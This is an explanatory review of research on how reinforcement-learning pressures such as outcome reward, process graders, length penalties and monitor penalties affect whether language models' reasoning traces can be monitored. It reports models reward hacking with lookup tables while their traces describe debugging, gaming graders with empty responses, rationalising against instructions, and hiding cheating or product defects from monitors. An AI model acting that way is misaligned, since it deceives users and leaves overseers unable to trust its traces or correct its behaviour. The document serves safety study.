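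To test the models, they added hints that pointed to wrong answers. One kind of hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another showed what looked like leaked grading code, and another said the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, read each response and judged whether the hint had influenced it. The instructions required the response to mention the hint explicitly. The score was

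monitorability = adjusted sensitivity × √(specificity without a hint × specificity with an unfollowed hint)

For example, a sensitivity of 0.75 and specificities of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a score of 0.64. The table gives the average change for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge tests. The early gain is the difference between the starting score and the best score in the first 300 steps. The late gain is the change from that best score during steps 300 to 800.

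| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Part of the contrast between early and late gains comes from how Xiong and colleagues calculated them. Scores vary from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next, so the best of several will usually exceed the starting score even if the model hasn't improved. Measuring the late gain from that peak makes later progress look smaller. The calculation was the same for all kinds of data, so it doesn't explain why the gains differed between them.

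The adjusted sensitivity is also the upper bound described earlier, so some of these gains might shrink or disappear if they were computed from the lower bound.

Monitorability also fell in some tests, which the averages don't show. After training on science alone, Qwen3-4B became slightly less monitorable on science questions. It became considerably less monitorable on code and in a test of sandbagging, where the prompt gives the model a reason to hide its knowledge. Training on a subject therefore doesn't reliably make traces about that subject more informative.

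### Why instruction following helped

Instruction-following data produced some of the largest gains, especially in combination with other data. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.54 with the other three kinds of data, 0.60 with instruction-following data alone and 0.63 with all four kinds. The DeepSeek model's corresponding peaks were 0.42, 0.39 and 0.50, so instruction-following data alone did slightly worse than the other three kinds.

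Xiong and colleagues also tried using the instruction-following data last, training the models for 600 steps on the other three kinds and then 600 steps on instruction following only. The peaks were 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the DeepSeek model, the highest for each model. These models were trained for 1,200 steps, compared with 800 for the others, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

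Among models without instruction-following training, those that followed instructions better were not consistently easier to monitor, and were sometimes harder. Models with better general performance were not reliably easier to monitor either. Training the DeepSeek model only on instruction following substantially lowered its performance on the other benchmarks.

A simple explanation is that these tasks reward a model for dealing with everything in the prompt. The hints in the tests are also part of the prompt, so the model may learn to mention them more often. If so, the training changed which parts of the prompt the traces discuss, and it would be less useful for monitoring other influences on the answer.

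### Narrower outputs and more attention to the prompt

Xiong and colleagues looked for changes in the models that accompanied higher monitorability. One was lower entropy, meaning less uncertainty about the next token. On medical questions, the correlation between the DeepSeek model's entropy and its monitorability was about −0.82. They suggest that training narrows the model's outputs to fewer patterns of reasoning, which are easier to monitor. But reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy, and monitorability rose early in training, so the two would correlate across checkpoints even if neither affected the other.

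They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much the network draws on each earlier token when computing the next. Monitorability tended to be higher when the trace and the answer gave more weight to the prompt, and lower when the answer gave more weight to the trace. The second result is the opposite of what one would expect if the trace had become more informative because the answer relied on it more. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the trace discusses the hint but the model takes the answer directly from the prompt.

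Another of their tests partly contradicts this. They changed a trace's conclusion and checked whether the model's answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability tended to pass this test more often on most tasks. For the DeepSeek model, the relationship varied but was positive in mathematics. This test gives more direct evidence of reliance than attention weights do, because it measures how changing the trace affects the answer. A weakness is that the tested models did not write the traces themselves. For three of the five question sets, for example, a larger model wrote them.

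The evidence therefore only partly supports the idea that computation explains the gains. Qwen3-4B's answers may have come to rely more on its traces, but the gains don't seem to have required this. The reward never depended on whether a trace mentioned a hint, so monitorability was, in the historical sense of function, a by-product of what the reward selected for. That would explain why monitorability didn't keep rising with performance.

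Monitorability was also lower when the training problems were harder. Xiong and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model on easy, medium or hard mathematics problems and obtained average monitorability scores of 0.39, 0.36 and 0.21, respectively. They suggest that the model succeeds too rarely on hard problems for the reward to sharpen its reasoning. Raising the limit on response length during training also lowered the score, from 0.36 to 0.29.

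Harder test questions also lowered monitorability. This need not conflict with the argument that long computations must pass through the trace, because these tests measure whether the trace mentions a hint. Solving a question may take pages of working, but copying the hinted answer takes almost none. A model that can't solve the problem may simply take the hint, and the question's difficulty then gives it no reason to write about doing so.

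### Shortcuts that traces leave out

In Xiong and colleagues' tests, models could not earn reward during training by using hints. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) studied what happens when training does reward a shortcut.

In one experiment, researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. The model could score about 75% by following the hint without calculating anything, and its accuracy levelled off near that figure. It followed wrong hints more and more often, but the hinted number seldom appeared in its traces. As training went on, changing the hint in the prompt affected the answer more than changing it in the trace, which means the hint was increasingly influencing the answer without going through the trace.

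In another experiment, larger Gemma models had to repair faulty programs. The prompt showed the tests the repaired program had to pass, and the reward depended only on those tests. The models learned to cheat by writing a table of the visible inputs and their expected outputs. The 4-billion-weight model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its success rate on hidden tests stayed near 32%. Its traces described ordinary debugging and almost never mentioned the table. The 12-billion-weight model's traces almost never mentioned it either.

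The models probably didn't need the trace for this. The prompt contained the expected outputs, and the answer was long enough for them to write out the table one entry at a time. If so, talk of debugging in the trace would have little effect on the result, so outcome reward would neither remove nor correct it.

Jia and colleagues also showed that the same reward can produce very different traces. They changed the training algorithm so that only positions in the trace contributed directly to the changes in the model's weights. The models still cheated, but now they usually wrote the table in the trace first. Whether a trace reveals a cheat therefore depends partly on which parts of the output contribute directly to the weight changes.

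Standard training with outcome reward made some traces less informative even when the model had no shortcut to learn. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and then tested it with wrong hints. As training continued, the model became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning often made traces less faithful in models that process both images and text. The early rise in monitorability is therefore not a general rule. Part of the difference may arise because Xiong and colleagues started with models that already had extensive reasoning training, whereas Jia and colleagues started with ordinary instruction-following models.

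These experiments show that traces omit the shortcut, but not that models conceal it, because the researchers did not penalise traces that mentioned it. Rewarding only the final answer could still indirectly favour traces that leave the shortcut out. In the example that Jia and colleagues print, the prompt tells the model not to put the test inputs in a table. A model that wrote down its plan to use a table might be more likely to remember the instruction and drop the plan, and so lose reward. Traces that didn't mention the plan would then succeed more often. The experiments didn't test this, but if it happens, the omission would serve a function even with no monitor reading the traces.

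### Reasoning towards a trained preference

In motivated reasoning, as in human myside bias, the reasoner favours a conclusion from the start and looks for support, which is different from leaving out a cause. To test whether a model's traces would show motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to give the model a preference and then instructed it to act against that preference.

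They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, in five settings. In the first, the reward favoured complying with harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. In the other four, the model gave advice on choices. Two of these involved a safe option and a risky one, and the reward favoured the safe option in one setting and the risky option in the other. The last two involved an immediate benefit and a larger, delayed one, and the reward again favoured a different option in each.

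In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt. An algorithm called KTO then made the highest-scoring response and its trace more likely, and the lowest-scoring response and its trace less likely. In the four choice settings, a simple rule scored each response 1 or 0 according to which option the model recommended. Apart from a penalty for misplaced tags, nothing in the trace affected the score.

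The HarmBench scores are less clear evidence about outcome reward because a second copy of Llama rated how fully each "completion" complied with the request, and a completion could include the trace. Howe and Carroll say their training put no direct pressure on the trace, but that description fits the four choice settings better than HarmBench.

After each round, the researchers tested the model with a "constitution", a list of principles in the prompt that opposed its trained preference. For example, a model trained to recommend immediate benefits was instructed to consider long-term value. In all five settings, the model followed the constitution less as training went on, and its traces contained more motivated reasoning. In one trace, a model defended writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people, raise awareness and so help combat racism. In another, a model recommended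 the immediate benefit because the user might not need the delayed one in a year.

To measure the trend, Howe and Carroll had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate each trace from 1 (genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 traces from a single setting and round. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When they counted scores of 1 and 2 as genuine and the rest as motivated, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.802.

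The agreement is good, but both raters could see the constitution and the conclusion that the trace reached, so they might have judged the reasoning more harshly because it led to a violation. A weak model that misunderstood a principle could also write reasoning that looked motivated. But a general inability to understand the principles would not explain why the distortions changed direction with the training. The model trained towards safety found reasons for caution, while the one trained towards risk found reasons to gamble.

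The prompt may also have encouraged justification, because in the four choice settings it asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before working through the constitution. This resembles the human experiments in which people committed to a position before giving reasons. Howe and Carroll also tried a prompt that told the model to follow the constitution directly. The model complied more on average, but in most settings compliance still declined during training and motivated reasoning still increased, though less smoothly. So the order of the questions strengthened the effect but does not fully explain it.

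### Traces that mislead a monitor

Howe and Carroll then tested whether these traces could mislead a monitor. They asked the original Llama 3 8B model, acting as the monitor, whether each response followed the constitution, once with only the final answer and once with the trace as well. They counted the cases in which it correctly detected a violation from the answer alone but approved the response after also reading the trace. This number rose during training in every setting.

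This shows that reading a trace can make a monitor's judgement worse. The rising number does not show that the traces became more persuasive, because the model also violated the constitution more often as training went on, giving the monitor more chances to make this error. To measure persuasiveness, one would need to know what share of the violations detected without the trace were approved once the monitor had read it. The count also leaves out violations the monitor noticed only with the trace's help, so it does not show whether the trace did more harm than good.

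A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this error far less often, on 0 to 2 of about 60 responses, and the number did not rise with training. Howe and Carroll note that companies often use small monitors because they are fast and cheap. A small monitor could refer uncertain cases to a larger one, but that would not help if the trace had made the small monitor confident in a wrong judgment.

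Howe and Carroll used one small model from 2024 and test sets of about 60 examples. They ran each experiment only once, so they report no error bars. They also rewarded the unwanted preference on every training example, which they doubt a leading developer would do, and they ask what would happen if only 5% of the responses were problematic.

Of the candidate functions, these results best support justification, but mainly as a description of what the traces did during the tests. Training did not include the constitutions, so the model never earned reward for explaining one away. The reward therefore did not select for such arguments, as the historical sense of function would require. The model more likely combined a newly trained preference with a general ability to give reasons, which it had learned from human text.

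The traces may also have been faithful. Howe and Carroll point out that a model could reason in a biased way and write down that reasoning accurately. Writing the justification might even help cause the violation, if the model would otherwise have followed the constitution. Making the trained model answer without a trace would test this. If it still broke the constitution as often, the trace would be only a justification.

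There is some evidence from other models that the bias is present before the trace begins. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied models from several families that changed their answers to match a hint and then wrote traces that justified the answer without mentioning the hint. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect this motivated reasoning. Before the model began its trace, the probes predicted motivated reasoning as well as a monitor that read the whole trace. Probes applied after the trace did better than the monitor.

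This is consistent with the model having already made a choice, but the early probes may have detected only that the model was unsure of the answer, which could also predict that it would follow a hint. In either case, the network contained information about the coming bias that a reader could not easily find in the trace.

Howe and Carroll chose tasks that they believed the model could do without a trace. They leave open whether motivated reasoning would be less common on tasks that require a trace. In a long calculation, a step distorted to suit a preferred conclusion may make the final answer wrong, and outcome reward would then select against the distortion.

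## Training experiments with process rewards and length penalties

Under outcome reward, a false step doesn't lower a model's reward unless it makes the final answer wrong. Process rewards address this directly by scoring individual steps. The grader is usually another language model, which researchers call a process reward model.

### Learning to grade steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind built an early process reward model for grade-school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Annotators read a model's solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect, even if the later arithmetic was sound. The reward model learned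 to predict these labels from 1,560 annotated solutions.

The researchers trained a second grader at lower cost by labelling every step according to whether the solution's final answer was right. Although this grader was trained without any judgements of individual steps, its scores agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with its own training labels. This may be specific to these problems.

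For reinforcement learning, the researchers had the model write 96 candidate solutions or steps, then trained it to imitate those that an answer checker or a grader preferred. They measured the share of answers that were wrong and the trace error, which is the share of correct answers whose trace contained at least one mistake.

| Training | Selection among 96 final solutions | Trace error | Wrong answers |
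|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on final answers, starting from a few worked examples | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Reward on final answers, starting from a few worked examples | Outcome-trained grader | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process-trained grader | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Imitation, then reward on final answers | Outcome-trained grader | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Imitation, then reward from the outcome-trained grader | Outcome-trained grader | 3.4% | 12.7% |
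| Imitation, then reward from the process-trained grader | Process-trained grader | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The first row supports the worry about outcome reward, since about one in five correct answers came with faulty reasoning. But trace error hardly differs across the last four rows, and the measurements are noisy. The 3.8% in the last row would be 0.5% if both annotators had to agree on a mistake, and 7.1% if one were enough. A model that had only imitated human solutions did as well as one that had also trained on step scores, as long as a grader picked the final solution. With a majority vote instead, its trace error was 11.4%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that imitating human steps and selecting solutions with a grader make traces more valid, but little evidence that rewarding steps during training helped further.

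OpenAI tried the same idea on harder problems and at a much larger scale. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Their grader estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. When the grader picked from many solutions to each problem, its pick was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, its pick was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

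Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the solution-writing model against the grader. They showed that the grader could recognise good solutions among those a fixed model wrote. Training is a harder test, because the solutions keep changing and any kind of bad solution that the grader scores highly becomes more common. Multiplying the step scores also favours solutions with fewer steps. If the grader gives each step a 95% chance of being correct, ten steps score 0.60 together and twenty score 0.36, so a model in training could raise its score by merging steps.

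### Text that pleases the grader

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. The only reward was a score from one of two openly released graders, each used in a separate run. The Skywork grader estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its last estimate was the reward. The Qwen grader looks for the first error, and the reward was its lowest score for any step.

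With the Skywork grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but flawed mathematics. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model now responded to every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The grader gave this sentence full reward because it contains no mathematical error.

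Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the Skywork reward came from style by having another model reword the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% could come from false mathematical content that the grader failed to catch rather than from better reasoning, since accuracy had barely changed.

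The graders had looked more reliable before training, when rewording ordinary solutions changed their scores by less than 0.1 in nearly all cases. But inserting a false assumption lowered a larger Skywork grader's score by only 0.15 on average. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen grader's score by only 0.07, so its scores barely depended on the question and couldn't show whether a solution answered it.

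These runs are close to a worst case. The model was too weak for the problems, so its attempts rarely included valid solutions, and reinforcement learning had little good reasoning to strengthen. The reward also had no answer check, which would have scored the one-sentence response zero. The runs show what a flawed process reward can select for by itself, but not how much harm the same grader would do as a small addition to an outcome reward.

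The failure also occurs with other graders. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports models that learned to get high scores with empty or nonsensical responses. In another run, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model produced no nonsense but put its whole solution into one long step, which defeated the purpose of grading step by step. *VeriGate* (2026) accordingly warns against making a learned grader the main source of reward.

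*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead builds solutions from operations with declared input and output types, so software can check every step without a learned grader. Persuasive style therefore can't influence the check. However, the check can't guarantee good reasoning, because a step may have the right form and still be the wrong thing to do.

People who are judged on their methods can likewise keep following an approved procedure that doesn't work. The one-sentence response is an extreme case, and the clearest example so far of a trace with a function other than computation. Training kept it because the grader scored it highly, even though it did nothing to produce an answer.

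### How a length penalty chooses between correct traces

Developers use length penalties because long traces are slow and expensive. A model gets a higher reward for reaching the answer in fewer tokens. Suppose a correct attempt of L tokens earns 1 − L/2000 and a wrong one earns 0. For a group of four attempts, GRPO would then calculate as follows.

| Attempt | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
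|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 1 | +1 | 0.9 | +1.35 |
| Correct, 800 tokens | 1 | +1 | 0.6 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.96 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.96 |

Both correct traces still become more probable, but the short one gains more than twice as much. The other trace's 600 extra tokens may be repetition, or they may explain why the method works. The reward is the same in either case, because the short trace reached the right answer without them. Training removes text that isn't needed to get the right answer, but a reader may need some of that text.

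The length penalty has a stronger effect on questions the model always gets right. If four correct attempts have 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, their rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Outcome reward alone would have left the model unchanged. With the penalty, the longest correct trace gets a more negative advantage than a wrong answer did in the first group. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would also be ten times smaller. Even a mild penalty may therefore have a strong effect on easy questions.

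### Compressing the traces of GPT-OSS-120B

Anwar and colleagues applied a length penalty of this kind to GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, before testing ways to repair the damage. The model made eight attempts at each science question, and the penalty applied only if all eight were correct. In that case, attempts up to the median length kept their full reward of 1, and the reward for longer attempts fell linearly to 0 for the longest.

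They tested the model on GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 subjects) and 60 AIME problems. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each trace for legibility and coverage on the 0-to-4 scales of Emmons and colleagues. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings. A trace with a legibility of 4 and a coverage of 3, for example, would score 3.46. The table gives average results before training, after 100 steps and after 200.

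| Test | Median tokens in the trace | Monitorability score | Coverage | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 881 → 367 → 261 | 3.794 → 3.617 → 3.480 | 3.670 → 3.394 → 3.235 | 50.4% → 46.5% → 44.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 258 → 115 → 89 | 3.958 → 3.910 → 3.872 | 3.927 → 3.849 → 3.793 | 78.6% → 76.7% → 75.5% |
| AIME | 2,646 → 1,583 → 1,255 | 3.869 → 3.734 → 3.628 | 3.783 → 3.579 → 3.413 | 77.9% → 60.8% → 58.8% |

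On GPQA-Diamond, the traces became 70% shorter and the score fell by 0.31, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. This drop of about 8% is small for so much compression, but the score started near its maximum, and its shortfall from 4 more than doubled. On MMLU-Pro, the score fell by only 0.09. Coverage fell more than the combined score on every test, so the traces mostly lost steps and did not become much harder to read.

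Averages are also a poor guide to the traces that would worry an overseer most. When Anwar and colleagues counted only the worst of four traces for each GPQA-Diamond question, the average fell from 3.64 to 3.14.

The fall on GPQA-Diamond is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, since the standard errors for comparable models are about 0.05 or less. But ratings from separate evaluations may not be comparable. For one version of the compressed model, which the researchers had trained further to repair its traces, the paper gives averages of 3.604 and 3.418 in different tables.

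Using a language model as the judge could bias the result in either direction. A capable judge may score a trace as if a missing step were there, which would understate the loss to a human reader. It may also score fuller text higher just because it is fuller, which would overstate the loss. Ratings by people who know the subjects would help to settle this. But even accurate ratings would measure only how complete and readable the traces are. Monitorability, in the sense used here, also depends on whether a monitor can predict something about the model's behaviour, which the ratings don't test.

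Accuracy on AIME fell by 19 percentage points after compression, which deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, where the effect on performance is called slight. The penalty applied only to science questions that the model solved in all eight attempts, where it could presumably leave out some of its reasoning and still answer correctly. The model seems to have carried the habit of writing less over to mathematics problems, where it left out reasoning it needed.

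Another result suggests that shortening the traces did not increase the share of useful text. The researchers tested which passages changed the probability of the trace's final answer by at least 0.1. On GPQA-Diamond, 29.0% of passages did so in the original model and 26.4% in the compressed model, a difference within the margin of error, although the average trace had shrunk from 71 sentences to 24. If the penalty had mainly cut passages without influence, the share should have risen. But the test can miss a passage that matters only in combination with later ones, or one that repeats a point the model has already used.

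The compressed model also became somewhat better at following instructions about how to write its trace, complying 9.1% of the time, up from 3.2%. Part of the increase is because a shorter trace has fewer chances to break a rule, and adjusting for length lowers the 9.1% to 6.1%. A model that can control its trace can more easily hide something in it, though this model's control is still poor.

### What readers can still predict from shorter traces

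Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested more directly what an observer can learn from shortened traces. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion weights on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, with three kinds of length pressure:

- ThinkPrune cuts every attempt off at a fixed length, so an attempt that hasn't reached its answer by then earns nothing.
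- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and lowers the reward for missing it in either direction.
- A group penalty compares each attempt's length with that of the other attempts at the same problem.

In the first test, other language models had to predict how the trained model would answer a question, such as whether a patient has diabetes. They knew its answer about a similar patient, and they made the prediction both with and without the trace for that patient. The score is the gain from the trace as a share of the largest possible gain:

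score = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Before training, the trace raised the predictors' accuracy for Olmo3-7B, one of the three models, from 64.2% to 77.9%, a score of 0.38. Lewis-Lim and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it is indirect, because a trace could help predict a model's behaviour without matching the computation inside the network.

Length training significantly lowered the score in 11 of 15 cases, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic level of glucose and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it still emphasised glucose in its traces, but it answered yes for about half the patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal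 ones. On this set of patients, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.12, because the model's answers were so erratic that the predictors could not have used any trace for one patient to predict its answer for another.

Across the 15 cases, changes in the score tracked changes in consistency much more closely than changes in length, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.46. The group penalty cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and slightly raised the model's score, while ThinkPrune shortened the traces of Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B by 42% and 29% without lowering either model's score. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare each model with itself before training, so some of the lost consistency could come from training on a narrow set of mathematics problems and not from the pressure to shorten traces. But ThinkPrune used the same problems and did little harm, so the form of the reward probably matters too.

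In the second test, a monitor read only the trace and judged whether something in the prompt had swayed the answer. When the prompt revealed the user's opinions, shorter traces remained easy to monitor. No trained model's monitorability score fell more than 0.08 below its starting value, even when traces had shrunk by 70%. Short traces often began by summarising the user's views and relating the answer to them, which takes only a sentence.

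The results were worse for medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with the shortest target, 512 tokens, lowered the score by more than 0.2 for all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. After L1 training with the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

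The traces failed in two ways. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the share of responses that the monitor judged to have ignored the cue rose from 6% to 40%, as the traces made a clinical case for the answer instead. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on clinical grounds, and such cases rose from 11% to 37%. In both models the shorter trace looked more like a justification. The cue also came to influence Qwen3-4B more, which makes a high score harder to reach, but its influence on Qwen3-8B changed little.

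The training problems contained none of these cues, so the length penalty didn't select for hiding them. The models learned to write less about mathematics and then also wrote less about the cues. A harsher test would put cues in the training problems, so that not admitting to using them would save tokens and earn reward.

### Word counts, length limits and rewards for being readable

Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether length penalties do harm. In *Reasoning under pressure*, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained models under several incentives, including a length penalty, a reward for the monitor's accuracy, and KL regularisation, which penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. In principle, KL regularisation should help keep a compressed trace close to ordinary language, though it would also slow changes that developers want.

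According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the length penalty in that study had no consistent effect on monitorability. But because the penalty counted words, the models unexpectedly learned to reason in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. A simple count would find very few words in Chinese text, so the models could lower the penalty without reasoning any less, though this would make their reasoning less legible to anyone who doesn't read Chinese.

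Lewis-Lim and colleagues also describe an opposing result from Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who predicted in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* that length penalties would make traces harder to monitor, and confirmed it in toy tasks with a penalty on length above a fixed threshold. The two studies used different tasks and penalties, so they don't directly contradict each other.

Anwar and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues tried to protect the trace by rewarding the monitor's accuracy, but got only limited and inconsistent gains. They suggest that a reward based only on whether the monitor is right gives the model little guidance about how to change its trace. In GRPO, if the monitor is wrong about every attempt in a group, this reward is the same for all of them and can't favour a slightly more informative trace.

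Raising the limit on response length can also make a model harder to monitor, as Xiong and colleagues found in mathematics training. The table shows their monitorability scores for each kind of test question.

| Limit during training | Code | Mathematics | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

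A length limit also pushes a model toward shorter responses, because a response cut off before its answer can't earn the accuracy reward. ThinkPrune works the same way. In this comparison, the tightest limit gave the highest score on every kind of question except science, where the middle limit scored 0.01 higher. The looser limits led to slightly better performance, so weaker reasoning doesn't explain their lower scores. Xiong and colleagues suggest that long responses become diffuse or redundant, which makes them harder to monitor. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison covers one small model and more than half of the average decline comes from code questions.

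These scores and those for GPT-OSS-120B measure different losses. A trace can mention a hint in one sentence, and a monitor may find that sentence more easily in a short text. Coverage requires every step, so omitting even one necessary step lowers it. A moderate length limit that mostly removes rambling could therefore help a monitor that looks for hints, while a penalty that keeps rewarding the shortest correct attempt will eventually cut steps a reader needs to check the answer.

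## Training experiments in which a monitor's verdict enters the reward

Unlike a length penalty, a monitor penalty depends on the content of the trace, so it directly affects the text that overseers most want to read. Penalising traces that a monitor flags can remove the flagged reasoning while the behaviour continues. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) credits this finding to a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues.

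### Cheating that the monitor almost never caught

Anwar and colleagues measured a severe case when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write short Python programs for problems from the MBPP collection. The reward depended on whether a program passed the tests shown in the prompt and on whether a monitor found signs of cheating in the trace. A program counted as a reward hack if it passed the visible tests but failed the full set, which included tests hidden from the model.

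On 192 new problems, with four attempts at each, 663 of the 768 programs (86.3%) were reward hacks. The monitor flagged 9 of the hacks (1.4%) and 3 of the other 105 programs (2.9%), so it was no more likely to flag a reward hack than any other program.

Anwar and colleagues wanted a damaged model to repair, so they trained three models and kept the one that cheated most. The monitor was also weak because it was an ordinary copy of the same small model. Some of the "hacks" may have been unintended mistakes, which leave nothing in the trace for the monitor to flag. In Zhou and Tao's similar experiment, human reviewers judged that 82% of 126 such programs had exploited the visible test.

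The low catch rate doesn't show how much the penalty contributed, because traces can fail to reveal cheating even without a penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models of 20 to 120 billion parameters with no monitor in the reward. The reward contradicted the prompt's instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favoured responses that exceeded it. By the end of training, an average of 87% of responses exploited the flawed reward, but a monitor flagged only 18% of those. In their traces, the models mostly kept discussing the task as the prompt described it.

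Some of the silence in Anwar and colleagues' model may therefore have come from outcome reward alone. A matching run without the monitor penalty would show how much the penalty added.

### The same monitor score with very different behaviour

Zhou and Tao's experiment comes closer to that comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MBPP problems with one visible test. Without a monitor, 98.4% of its programs ended up as reward hacks.

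Two of their monitors scored how early in the trace the model settled on its final answer. The researchers cut the trace short, had the model answer from the fragment, and checked whether that answer matched its final one. An early match raised the score, because they assumed that cheating on this task took little reasoning. Without a penalty, the typical score was 1, the maximum.

They then trained the model three times against each of these monitors, changing only the random seed. All six runs ended with a median score of zero, but the share of reward hacks was 9%, 13%, 16%, 88%, 93% and 94%. In the three runs with the highest shares, the sign that the monitor was meant to detect had disappeared, but most of the cheating remained. The test for concealment described earlier checks for this pattern.

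The first three runs look better, but Zhou and Tao don't claim that the penalty controlled their cheating. Training lasted only 120 steps, and one of the other runs didn't switch to near-total cheating until step 96. With more training, the first three might have switched too.

A developer who saw only the median score could not have told the six runs apart. The average score would not have helped either, since for one monitor it was lower in the run with 93% hacks (0.02) than in the two runs with far fewer hacks (0.13 and 0.15).

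A third monitor, a probe of the network's internal activity, failed for a different reason. It had worked in tests before training, but during training the researchers applied it at a different point in the text. Its score was close to zero from the first recorded step, so the model had almost no penalty to avoid, and all three runs ended with hack rates above 95%. A low score can therefore come from a misplaced monitor as well as from evasion.

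None of the three monitors was strong to begin with. Given one cheating program and one honest one, they rated the cheating one as more suspicious 73% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need a separate check on behaviour, such as hidden tests, to know whether training against a monitor has worked.

### Concealment on new tasks

Concealment learned on one set of tasks can carry over to tasks the model never trained on. Anwar and colleagues cite 2026 work by Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, who found this even when the penalty applied only to the visible output and no grader scored the trace. This fits the theoretical argument that hiding traces from the grader protects them only partly, though it doesn't show how the pressure reached the traces.

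Models may also learn concealment by reading about monitors. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Reilly Haskins and colleagues in which GPT-OSS-120B played a customer-support agent for an invented company. The researchers first trained it on documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that read traces and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detected concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the trace.

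Before this training, 98.8% of the model's responses admitted known defects. Afterwards, 17.3% admitted them, 55.6% denied them, and the rest refused to answer or evaded the question. A monitor reading the traces caught 39.5% of the denials.

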